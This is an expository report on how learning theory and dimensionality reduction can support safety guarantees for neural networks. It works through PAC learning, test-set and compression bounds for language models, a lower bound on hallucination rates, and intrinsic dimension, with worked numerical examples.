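# Learning theory and dimensionality reduction as a basis for safety guarantees about neural networks

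## What a guarantee about a learned system says

Learning theory studies when a program fitted to examples will also work on new ones. Dimensionality reduction is a family of methods for describing something with fewer numbers. Both matter for the safety of artificial intelligence because it lacks the usual engineering assurances. Engineers can use control theory to validate that an aircraft is extremely unlikely to fail. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, an overview from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that nobody yet has a way to produce similar guarantees for modern machine learning.

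A learned system is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that a computer has fitted to data. Most learned systems in this report are neural networks.

### Fitting a network to data

A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or codes for pieces of text. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of parameters, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the results to the next layer, until the last layer produces a set of scores. Training starts from random parameter values. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network and uses a formula called the loss to measure how far the outputs are from the wanted ones. It then works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds, the outputs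 on the training examples are mostly right. A large network has billions of parameters, and no person picks their final values.

Take a network that labels messages to a chatbot as harmful or harmless. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a widely used textbook, define the objects that a guarantee about such a network needs. The input distribution, D, gives the probability of each possible message. Developers do not know D and see only samples from it. The hypothesis class, H, is the set of models that training could return: for a network of fixed design, one model for each setting of the parameters. The training error of a model h is the share of the training examples that it labels wrongly. Its true error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh message from D:

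err(h) = P[ h(x) ≠ correct label of x ], for x sampled from D

Training error is easy to compute but can be far lower than true error. A model that stores every training message with its label and marks every other message "harmless" has zero training error. If half of all messages are harmful and exact repeats almost never occur, its true error is about one half. A guarantee has to rule out this failure, which is called overfitting.

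### Probably approximately correct

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave the first precise version of the guarantee that much of the field still uses, now known as "probably approximately correct", or PAC. In words: with enough examples, training will very probably return a model whose true error is small. In symbols, choose an error tolerance ε and a chance of bad luck δ, both between 0 and 1. A class H is PAC learnable if there is a training procedure and a number of examples m(ε, δ) such that, for every distribution D and every correct labelling that some model in H reproduces perfectly, training on at least m(ε, δ) independent examples returns a model h with

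P[ err(h) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the random choice of training examples. Neither ε nor δ can be zero in general, because a sample may by chance consist of one message repeated, and even a representative sample misses some fine detail of D.

The proof for a finite class is short. Take a model whose true error is above ε. Each random example has a chance of more than ε of exposing it, so it gets through m independent examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). If the class holds |H| models, the chance that any bad one gets through is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

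m = ln(|H|/δ) / ε

For a class of a million models, a tolerance of 1% and a δ of 5%, about 1,700 examples are enough. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the class size, which is why the theory can deal with large classes.

Real labels rarely match any model in the class perfectly. The "agnostic" form of the guarantee does not require a perfect match, but it is weaker. Under it, the trained model's true error is at most ε above that of the best model in H. If the best model errs on 20% of messages, the trained model can err on up to 20% plus ε.

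Some restriction on the class is unavoidable, though. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that any procedure that learns yes/no labels from a sample smaller than half the number of possible inputs fails on some distribution. A perfect labelling rule exists for that distribution, yet with probability at least 1/7 the procedure returns a model with a true error of 1/8 or more. So choosing H always means assuming something about the task.

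### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee about a learned system has four parts: the property, the inputs covered, the permitted failure rate, and the confidence together with its assumptions. If any part is missing, nobody can tell what would violate the guarantee.

The property is the condition that must hold, stated precisely enough that someone can decide whether each output meets it. Stating a property this precisely is easy for "the label is correct" when labels exist, but hard for much of what people want from an AI system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes building systems with quantitative guarantees, uses the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world outside the program, so a formal version of the rule would need a very detailed model of that world.

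A guarantee covers either a distribution of inputs, as in PAC learning, or a set of inputs. Failure rate and confidence are easy to confuse. With "95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%", the system may still fail almost once in a hundred uses, and the method that produced the limit may give a wrong limit up to one time in twenty. The table lists the parts of three guarantees about the message filter.

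| | Test of one finished model | PAC guarantee for training | Proof over a set of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | The label is correct | The label is correct | The label stays the same |
| Inputs covered | Messages from D | Messages from D | Every one-letter variant of a given message |
| Permitted failure rate | A limit computed from the test results | ε | Zero |
| Confidence and assumptions | 95%, if the test cases are independent samples from D | 1 − δ, if the training examples are independent samples from D and H contains a perfect model | No sampling error, but the proof and its description of the network must be right |

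### Average case and worst case

The test and the PAC result in the table are average-case guarantees, which limit how often the system fails over a stated distribution. The proof is a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every input in a stated set. Valiant's original definition included both kinds. The learned program had to give no false positives on any input, but it could miss true positives as long as the total probability of these misses was small. Valiant could require this because he worked with restricted classes of logical formulas that can be learned this way.

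An average failure rate does not show which messages the filter fails on. Suppose it fails on 3 messages in 10,000 and handles 100 million messages. That makes 30,000 failures, which could be harmless oddities or the most dangerous requests of all. The problem is worse with an attacker, who does not sample from D but searches for an input that fails and can then send it repeatedly. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says of safety arguments in general that average-case behaviour gives no high assurance if an attacker can force the model into rare but unsafe states. The agenda also mentions training proposals with proofs that a property such as honesty will hold in a fraction 1 − ε of cases, but leaves open what could limit the damage in the rest.

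Worst-case guarantees avoid this problem, but tests alone can establish one only if the set of inputs it covers is small enough to try every member. Otherwise, somebody has to reason about inputs that nobody has run. The set may also be very small compared with what users will send, as with the one-letter variants above. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and sound upper bounds on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero, at level 9. Even those proofs hold only relative to a mathematical model of the system's surroundings.

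### Two guarantees for one fixed model

The simplest average-case guarantee needs no theory of training. Finish the model, freeze it, collect n fresh cases from D, and count the failures. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded measurements can stray from its expected value. For failures scored 0 or 1, and counting only the harmful direction, where the true rate exceeds the measured one, it gives

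P[ true rate − measured rate > t ] ≤ e^(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 20 / 2n). With n = 10,000, the margin is 0.0122, or about 1.2 percentage points. If a filter fails on 200 of the 10,000 cases, its measured failure rate is 2%, and the guarantee is that its true rate is at most 3.2%. (The two-sided version in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David gives a margin of 1.36 points.) The formula does not depend on the number of parameters. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of n, reducing it to a tenth of a point takes about 1.5 million cases.

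The test cases must be fresh for this limit to hold. If developers try 1,000 versions on the same 10,000 cases and keep the best, they need a limit that holds for all 1,000 at once, and the margin grows to 2.2 points. Training is a much larger search of the same kind. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David observe, a model with d parameters stored at 64 bits each is one of at most 2^(64d) possible models. For a million parameters and 10,000 training examples, the same calculation gives a margin of roughly 4,700 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100%, so this limit is true but useless, and is usually called a vacuous bound. Compression bounds shrink the margin by counting only the models that have a short description.

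When a test run produces no failures, a direct calculation gives a much tighter upper limit on the failure rate than Hoeffding's inequality. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). At p = 3/n this is e^(−3), or just under 5%. A rate above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper limit. Ten thousand tests without a failure give a limit of 0.03%, about forty times tighter than the 1.2% from Hoeffding. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million uses, a tester needs three million tests without a failure.

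The rule is useful for checking informal claims. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. If each mile counts as an independent trial, a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failure. "Probably" therefore means about 63% confidence here, and the 95% upper limit is three failures per million miles. They also caution that human drivers may start to behave more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. This would be a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs tested and those met in use, and more test miles from before the change would not correct for it.

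### Describing a system with fewer numbers

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard introduction to dimensionality reduction. Suppose two units inside a network produce these pairs of readings on five inputs: (3, 1), (3, 5), (6, 6), (7, 9) and (11, 9). Each unit's readings average 6. Subtracting this average leaves (−3, −5), (−3, −1), (0, 0), (1, 3) and (5, 3). The squares of these ten numbers add up to 88, which is a measure of the total variation.

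PCA looks for the direction along which the points spread out most. It multiplies the deviations together and adds up the products, which gives a small table with rows (44, 36) and (36, 44). The eigenvectors of this table, the directions that it stretches without turning, are the principal components. The first is the diagonal on which both readings rise together, and it accounts for 80 of the 88 units of variation. The second, at right angles to it, is the line on which one reading rises as the other falls, and it accounts for the other 8. Dropping the second direction reduces each pair to a single number, the average of its two deviations: −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. This halves the number of values while keeping 91% of the variation. The readings rebuilt from these averages are approximate, so the first pair comes back as (2, 2) instead of (3, 1). With thousands of units the calculation is the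 same, and the analyst keeps the few directions that account for most of the variation.

Researchers can reduce the dimension of a neural network's parameters, activations or inputs. Reducing the parameters means restricting training to a few directions, or rewriting the trained parameters using fewer numbers. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input, like the readings above, and reducing them means describing them by a few directions. Reducing the inputs means describing the cases of interest by a few quantities. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 brightness values, but a few numbers for position, tilt and thickness may be enough to generate every image of a printed digit that a given machine will process.

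A smaller description can help a proof by leaving fewer cases to cover. Fewer free parameters mean fewer candidate models, and so a smaller margin between training error and true error. A 784-pixel image with ten brightness levels per pixel has 10^784 possible versions, whereas three quantities with ten levels each give 1,000 cases, which a computer can check in moments. A worst-case guarantee would still need an argument covering the values between the levels. A smaller description is also easier to inspect, since a person can examine ten directions but not ten billion parameters. AISI raises the possibility that a few large-scale variables, rather than billions of parameters, might be enough to describe training usefully, but lists this among its open questions.

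A proof about a reduced description applies to the real network only if somebody also bounds what the reduction lost. In the PCA example, suppose the network behaves dangerously whenever the first reading is larger than the second, as in (3, 1) and (11, 9). Every rebuilt pair has two equal readings, so a check on the reduced data would find no danger, although the reduction kept 91% of the variation. PCA ranks directions by spread, and the directions with the most spread may not be the ones that matter for safety. Cutting the number of parameters may also leave a class with no model that does the task well, and then the margin is narrow around a high error.

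A short description can still be unreadable. A compressed file is shorter than the original text, but a person can't read it, and a single principal component may mix thousands of units in proportions that match no human concept. A proof can be useful even if no human can follow it. The top level of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale requires a proof concise enough for humans to read and check, but they add that the level below suffices for a formal proof, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that no human understands.

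## Bounding error on unseen data by compressing the model

Counting every possible setting of a million parameters gave a margin of thousands of percentage points between training error and true error. Compression bounds replace that count with the length of the trained model's description. Researchers have used them to bound the error of language models with up to 70 billion parameters.

### Why bounds that count parameters fail

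The classical measure of a hypothesis class is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which also works for classes with infinitely many models. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs yes or no, some model in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, a class might contain every model that marks a number "harmful" when it exceeds some threshold. These models can label any single number either way, but none marks the smaller of two numbers harmful and the larger harmless, so the class has a VC dimension of 1. The class of straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side has a VC dimension of 3.

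For a class with VC dimension d and m training examples, the gap between training error and true error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

c × √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / m )

for every model in the class at once, where c is a fixed constant. In standard networks d grows at least roughly in step with the number of parameters. With c set to 1, a million parameters and 10,000 examples give a margin of about 1,000 percentage points.

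The VC dimension of a standard network is at least finite. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity* (Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) proves this for almost every design in common use, however large the parameters become. The condition in the title means that the network's operations come from a family of functions for which any definable set of numbers is a finite collection of points and intervals. Addition, multiplication and exponentials qualify, and these are enough to build the attention layers in language models. Sine does not, because it changes sign infinitely often. The class of models that answer "yes" when sin(θx) is positive has an infinite VC dimension, even though θ is its only parameter.

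The theorem leaves out most of what a numerical guarantee needs. It applies to one network size at a time, gives no sharp constants, and does not guarantee that training will find a good model. It covers recurrent networks, which feed their output back in as input, only when they are unrolled to a fixed number of steps. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that finite sample complexity is too coarse a property to distinguish standard designs.

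In 2016, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* that standard networks can fit training images even when the labels are replaced with random ones. If there are two equally likely labels, such a network has a training error near zero and a true error of 50%. A margin between training and true error that holds for every model in the class and every distribution must therefore be at least 50 points at that sample size, even when the labels are real and the network does well on new images.

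A statement that one margin covers every model in a class is an instance of uniform convergence. In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued that such a margin can be too large to be useful even if the class includes only the models that training actually returns. They constructed cases in which every trained model has a low true error but gets almost everything wrong on some other training set that was just as likely to be drawn. A margin that covers every such pair of model and training set must be close to 100 percentage points.

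### A margin for each description length

A compression bound gives each model its own margin, even within the same class, and the margin widens with the length of the model's description. A model that has memorised noise needs a long description, so its margin is wide.

The derivation starts with a code that must be fixed before anyone sees the training data. The code turns each model h into a string of C(h) bits, and no string is the beginning of another. Each model gets the weight 2^(−C(h)). This is the chance that a series of fair coin flips would spell out its string, so the weights of all the models add up to at most 1.

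For a single model chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true error exceeds the training error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2mt²). Now allow each model a share of the total failure probability δ in proportion to its weight, so that the bound for h may fail with probability δ × 2^(−C(h)). Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to this share and solving for t gives the margin for h. The chance that the bound fails for any model at all is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

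true error ≤ training error + √( (C(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

With 10,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the bound for a model with a 100-bit description adds a margin of 6.0 percentage points to the training error. At 1,000 bits the margin is 18.7 points, and at about 28,850 bits, or 3.6 kilobytes, it reaches 100 points, so the bound is vacuous whatever the training error. A million parameters stored at 16 bits each take 16 million bits, which gives a margin of about 2,350 points. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 550 million examples.

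The inequality holds for all models at once, so it applies however the model was trained. Developers can search as widely as they like, provided the description covers every choice they made after seeing the data. The smallest possible C(h) is the length of the shortest program that outputs h, its Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute that length in general, so published results use the size of an actual compressed file, plus a small number of extra bits to mark where the file ends.

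PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this from one model to a probability distribution over models. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, give a standard form:

true error(Q) ≤ training error(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / 2m )

The prior P is a distribution over models fixed in advance, and Q is the distribution that training produces. The two errors are averages over models drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P. If Q puts all its probability on one model h, this term becomes ln(1/P(h)), which is C(h) ln 2 for the weights used above.

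Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used PAC-Bayes to compute the first non-vacuous bound for neural networks with many more parameters than training examples. Their networks were stochastic, with parameters drawn at random from a distribution around the trained values. If many nearby settings work equally well, the distribution can be wide, and a wide distribution takes fewer bits to describe than exact values because it leaves out the last digits of each parameter.

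The compressed description can be of a prompt instead of a network. Madras and colleagues left the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash unchanged and searched for an instruction, or prompt, that made it detect hate speech in online comments. Their prior was the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt after reading a short description of the task. "Is this hate speech?" is very likely under that prior and takes about 25 bits to encode. Its error was 13.1% on at most 160 training comments and 11.2% on test comments, with a bound of 46.8% at 90% confidence. A much longer prompt, found by optimising accuracy alone, had a lower training error (8.7%) but a higher test error (14.1%), and its bound was 163%. In this case, penalising length therefore favoured the prompt with the lower test error, although a bound of 46.8% is only slightly below the 50% error expected from random guessing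 on a yes/no task. According to Madras and colleagues, earlier work by Akinwande and colleagues (2023) had brought prompt bounds within a few percentage points of the test error on image classification, where labelled data were plentiful.

### Bounds for pretrained language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 4 bits means the model gave that token a probability of 1/16, as it would if choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't directly apply to this loss because it requires independent measurements with a limited range. Neighbouring tokens depend on each other, and the loss can be arbitrarily large.

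Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, handled the dependence between tokens by treating each document as one example. To limit the loss, they mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing, so every token has a probability of at least α divided by the vocabulary size. With α at 1% and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the loss on any token is at most about 22 bits.

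They then had to shrink the description to a few kilobytes, using a method they call SubLoRA. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, keeps a table of parameters fixed and trains an update to it that is the product of two narrow tables. For a 768 by 768 table, a rank-4 update needs 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. SubLoRA generates all the LoRA numbers by multiplying a much shorter list, w, by a fixed random matrix. A random seed reproduces both this matrix and the network's starting values, so the description consists mainly of w, rounded to a few possible values and compressed.

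They trained a network of GPT-2's design with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with more than 9 billion tokens. The best bound on the loss was 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for random guessing. The bound on how often the model's top choice for the next token is wrong was 96.41%. A conventionally trained network of the same design had a much lower loss on held-out text than the SubLoRA model, 4.35 bits per token compared with 10.53. These losses are equivalent to choosing among about 20 and about 1,500 equally likely tokens, respectively. The SubLoRA model also often produced ungrammatical text. But the conventional network's bound was 70.76 bits per token, which is vacuous because it is higher than the loss from random guessing.

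Lotfi and colleagues also report that bounds improve with model size, and take this as evidence against the idea that larger models are simply better at repeating their training data. But the loss bound fell only slightly, from 12.12 bits at 124 million parameters to 12.01 at 849 million, and the bound on top-choice errors rose slightly, from 96.41% to 96.51%. They did tune the smallest model much more thoroughly than the others.

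*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, uses tokens as the examples, which gives a far larger m. The proof uses the difference between the loss on the next token and its expected value given the text so far. This difference averages zero over the possible next tokens, whatever the earlier text was. Azuma's inequality limits how far a running sum of these differences can get from zero, even though the tokens are not independent, and gives a formula of the same form as Hoeffding's.

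With so many examples, ordinary rounding of the parameters compresses the model enough. Bounds were computed for publicly available 2-bit-per-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models, using Amber, a text collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Bound on | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | LLaMA2-70B | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (bits per token) | 4.28 | 4.51 | 6.39 | 14.97 |
| Top-choice errors | 47.50% | 47.85% | 58.26% | 99.99% |
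| Misses by the top 100 choices | 12.56% | 14.44% | 25.04% | 99.68% |

The largest model has the worst bound because of its size. At 2 bits each, its 70 billion parameters take 140 billion bits. Over 1.2 trillion tokens, this adds about 20 percentage points to the bound on top-choice errors, compared with about 6 points for 7 billion parameters.

The token-level bound makes a weaker claim than the document-level one. It bounds the expected loss if someone redrew the next token after each context in the collection, so it does not cover new contexts, which include nearly everything users type. This restriction matters less in antibody design, where biologists often start from a known sequence and ask which change to make next. Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds there too.

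The next improvement took account of how developers choose model size. For a fixed computing budget, the best results come from keeping the ratio of parameters to training tokens at about 1 to 20. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, derived a bound for models trained in this way. Their central quantity is the complexity 𝒞, the description length per training token, measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Azuma's inequality gives a margin in proportion to √𝒞 times the largest possible loss. They proved an inequality that also uses the measured variation of the loss, and so reduced the largest term to one in proportion to 𝒞 itself, which is smaller because 𝒞 is below 1. Four terms make up the gap between the original model's training loss and the bound:

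𝒞 ln V + Σ√𝒞 + √(2𝒞) + rounding loss

V is the size of the vocabulary and Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. The √(2𝒞) term comes from mixing in uniform guesses, and the last term is the increase in training loss when the parameters are rounded. For a typical case, with 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, Finzi and colleagues put 𝒞 at about 1/9. The terms are then roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, for a gap of about 1.8 nats. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8 nats, which is nearly twice the training loss but far below the roughly 11 nats for random guessing.

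They evaluated the formula on Pythia, a family of open models with published training data and intermediate versions. The bound fell as the models grew, but only the two smallest terms shrank. At a fixed number of bits per parameter, 𝒞 ln V and √(2𝒞), which make up most of the gap, stay the same at every size. They had to leave out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it no longer worked after rounding.

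To argue that larger models also contain less information per parameter, Finzi and colleagues turned to prequential coding. In this scheme, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first piece of data using the model's predictions, both train on it, and they repeat the process for each later piece with the updated model. At the end, the receiver has the data and the trained model, though the sender never sent any parameters. Finzi and colleagues estimate the information in the model as the extra bits this takes compared with encoding the same data using the final model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this excess the regret of the code and uses it as a complexity penalty. For the Pythia models, Finzi and colleagues' estimate grew only about as fast as the square root of the number of parameters. It stayed above the simple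 count of bits over the sizes tested, but they expect it to fall below that count at 20 to 30 billion parameters.

The estimate is not a strict upper limit on the model's description length. *Requential Coding* (2026) derives a rigorous bound from the length of a code based on training data that a model generates itself. With the data fixed at 2 billion tokens, both its bounds and the true test loss improved as model size increased.

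### Answers that a program can check

Most users want to know whether a model's answer is right, which next-token loss does not directly measure. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) computed bounds on the accuracy of models trained this way.

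The difficulty is that a model's answer to a prompt is random, with probabilities that depend on the model, and there are far too many possible answers to add up. Zhu and colleagues separated the randomness from the model with the Gumbel-max method. At each step, a language model computes a score for every token, and the usual procedure turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The Gumbel-max method instead adds random noise to each score and takes the token with the highest total. If each noise value is −ln(−ln U), with U drawn evenly between 0 and 1, each token is chosen with the same probability as under the usual procedure. For example, if the scores correspond to probabilities of 80% and 20%, the first token has the higher total 80% of the time.

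The noise values come from the same distribution for every model, so one can think of them as drawn before training and supplied with the prompt. An answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model, and the argument from Hoeffding and description length goes through. For m training prompts, n answers to each and a reward of 0 or 1, the result is

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √( (C(h) ln 2 + 2 ln C(h) + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

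Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Since that model is fixed, only the changes to it count towards C(h). They first trained a teacher with ordinary LoRA and reinforcement learning. They then trained a student by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes answers and the teacher's probabilities provide a correction at every token. The student used TinyLoRA, which here leaves 16 trainable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in all. They rounded each of these numbers to one of five shared levels and compressed the resulting list. Five was the best of the ten level counts they tried, and they added 4 bits to the description to account for that choice.

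Training a student this small directly by reinforcement learning gave bounds 15% lower on average. Ordinary LoRA on the same model gave vacuous bounds even at rank 1, its smallest setting.

To save computation, they measured accuracy on 4,096 randomly chosen prompts with 64 answers each. This sampling adds about 2.2 points to the margin. The last column of the table comes from putting their figures into the full formula at 95% confidence.

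| Task | Training prompts | Description length (bits) | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These margins agree with the 6 to 11% gap that Zhu and colleagues report between the bound and the student's measured accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51% above the measured accuracy of the untrained base model, and the students kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Part of the gain over the base model may come from learning the answer format, since the checks on general knowledge and database queries accept only answers in a prescribed form.

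The margins deserve less attention than the proof's assumption that the base model is fixed independently of the training prompts. This assumption may not hold, because some of the prompts come from public collections that are older than the model. If Qwen3.5-4B saw these questions during pretraining, its accuracy on them could be higher than on new ones, and the bound would not follow. The LLaMA2 bounds avoid this problem because their description covers the whole model. Zhu and colleagues also caution that the deployed inputs must come from the same distribution as the training prompts, and that nobody has shown that such strong compression works on models a hundred times larger.

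### What the bounds add to a test

Each of these bounds applies only to the compressed model, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy that version. With SubLoRA, that model writes ungrammatical text. The students in the reinforcement-learning work lose only a modest amount of performance, and rounding to 2 bits is already a common way to save memory. Extending a guarantee to the original network requires a bound on the difference between the two models. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) includes such a term in its theorem. It bounds the error of a substitute that uses only a few concepts from a larger pool, then adds the measured difference in loss between the substitute and the original, plus a margin for sampling.

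A compression bound also limits only the average error, so a student's failures may include every programming task where a mistake would open a security hole. Bounds on next-token loss are even less directly related to safety. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of a model's output may be more relevant than its loss on natural text.

Compression bounds compare least favourably with bounds from a fresh test set. In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for labelled prompts that were not used in training. It has no description-length term, because the model is fixed before anyone draws the prompts. With 4,096 prompts and 64 answers to each, the margin is 2.4 points at 95% confidence. Holding back 4,096 of the mathematics problems, less than 1% of the total, would therefore cut the margin from 10.9 points to 2.4, and would work just as well for the uncompressed teacher.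 A test set also gives a smaller margin in the hate-speech task, where data are scarce. There, the compression bound exceeded the training error by 34 points, whereas 160 fresh comments would give a margin of 8.5 points at the same confidence.

One practical advantage of compression bounds is that they hold for every model at once, so developers can try any number of versions without using up a test set. But a test set's margin of error grows only slowly with reuse, so this advantage rarely makes up for the difference.

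Testing can show that a network works on new data, but defenders of the approach mostly hope that a bound will help explain why. Lotfi and colleagues argue that simple word statistics cannot account for their token-level bounds. Their best bound for a Markov chain, which predicts each token from the last few by counting, was 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for a rounded GPT-2, and longer contexts made the Markov chain's bound worse. They also found that rounding a network more and more coarsely destroyed its memory of random number sequences much sooner than its grasp of patterned ones. This fits the idea that what a network retains after compression is what it can apply to new data.

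They also reply to the objection about repeated contexts. The next token is often uncertain even in a familiar context, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model can't do well on redrawn tokens just by remembering the old ones. An approximation of the quantity they bound had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks across GPT-2 models of different sizes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-2 came in only four sizes and almost any measure that improves steadily with size would correlate strongly with accuracy.

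The bounds have some support as explanations of generalization, but they currently give a weaker guarantee about a single finished model than a modest test set from the same distribution would.

### A lower limit on false statements

Learning theory can also show that some errors are unavoidable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) proves a lower bound on how often a base model (one that has only been pretrained) generates plausible falsehoods.

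Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Let err be the probability that the model generates an error. Now consider a quiz in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked evenly from E. The language model can serve as a classifier for this quiz: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If this classifier is wrong on a share err_quiz of the statements, then

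err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − γ

The last term, γ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to the whole set of statements above the threshold.

The proof adds up the classifier's mistakes. Twice err_quiz equals the share of E that lies above the threshold plus the training probability of the valid statements below it. Each error above the threshold has a model probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model generates such errors at least as often as their share of E. Below the threshold, the model's total probability is within γ of the training distribution's. Each valid statement there has a model probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and errors account for the rest. If the classifier gets 10% of the quiz wrong, there are 1,000 errors for each valid statement,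 and γ is 1%, then the model generates errors at least 18.9% of the time.

The bound is informative only where valid statements are hard to tell from errors. Spelling has patterns that a model can learn, so err_quiz can be close to zero. A stranger's date of birth follows no pattern, and if it never appeared in the training text, no classifier can distinguish it from other dates. Calibration is a mild requirement. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that assigns every statement the same probability has a γ of zero, even if it has learned nothing about the language. The bound assumes that the training text is all true, and they expect false statements in it to raise the error rate further.

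"I don't know" is not a false statement, so a model that always gives this answer has an error rate of zero. The theorem still holds because such a model is badly miscalibrated. It puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in the training text, so γ is close to 1 and the lower bound drops to about zero. Developers can therefore avoid false statements by training a model further to abstain, but the model will then answer fewer questions.

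Whether that training happens depends partly on how developers score answers. If a correct answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score by 0.1. If a wrong answer instead loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

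## Counting the parameters a learned behaviour needs

For their bounds, Zhu and colleagues trained student models to solve mathematics problems by adjusting only 3,984 numbers in a model with 4 billion parameters. A network's parameter count can therefore be a poor guide to how much it has learned in a given round of training. Researchers have developed two better measures. Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of trainable parameters needed to reach a set share of the performance achieved by training all of them. The local learning coefficient, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, measures how many parameters effectively constrain a trained network near its solution.

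### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues introduced intrinsic dimension for neural networks in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). Ordinary training can move a network's D parameters in any direction. Li and colleagues let training move them in only d directions, which they picked at random beforehand:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of D starting values, P is a fixed random table with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers. Training changes only z, and each number in z shifts all the parameters at once. The experimenter repeats the training with larger and larger d, and the intrinsic dimension is the first d at which performance reaches, say, 90% of what ordinary training achieves.

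The intrinsic dimension can be far below D. For example, suppose a model has 1,000 parameters, and its loss is zero whenever the first 500 add up to 1 and the other 500 add up to 2. With d = 1, training has two equations to satisfy but only one unknown, so there is almost never a solution. With d = 2, there are two unknowns, and nearly every random P gives a solution. The intrinsic dimension is 2 because a solution can move in 998 independent directions without changing the loss.

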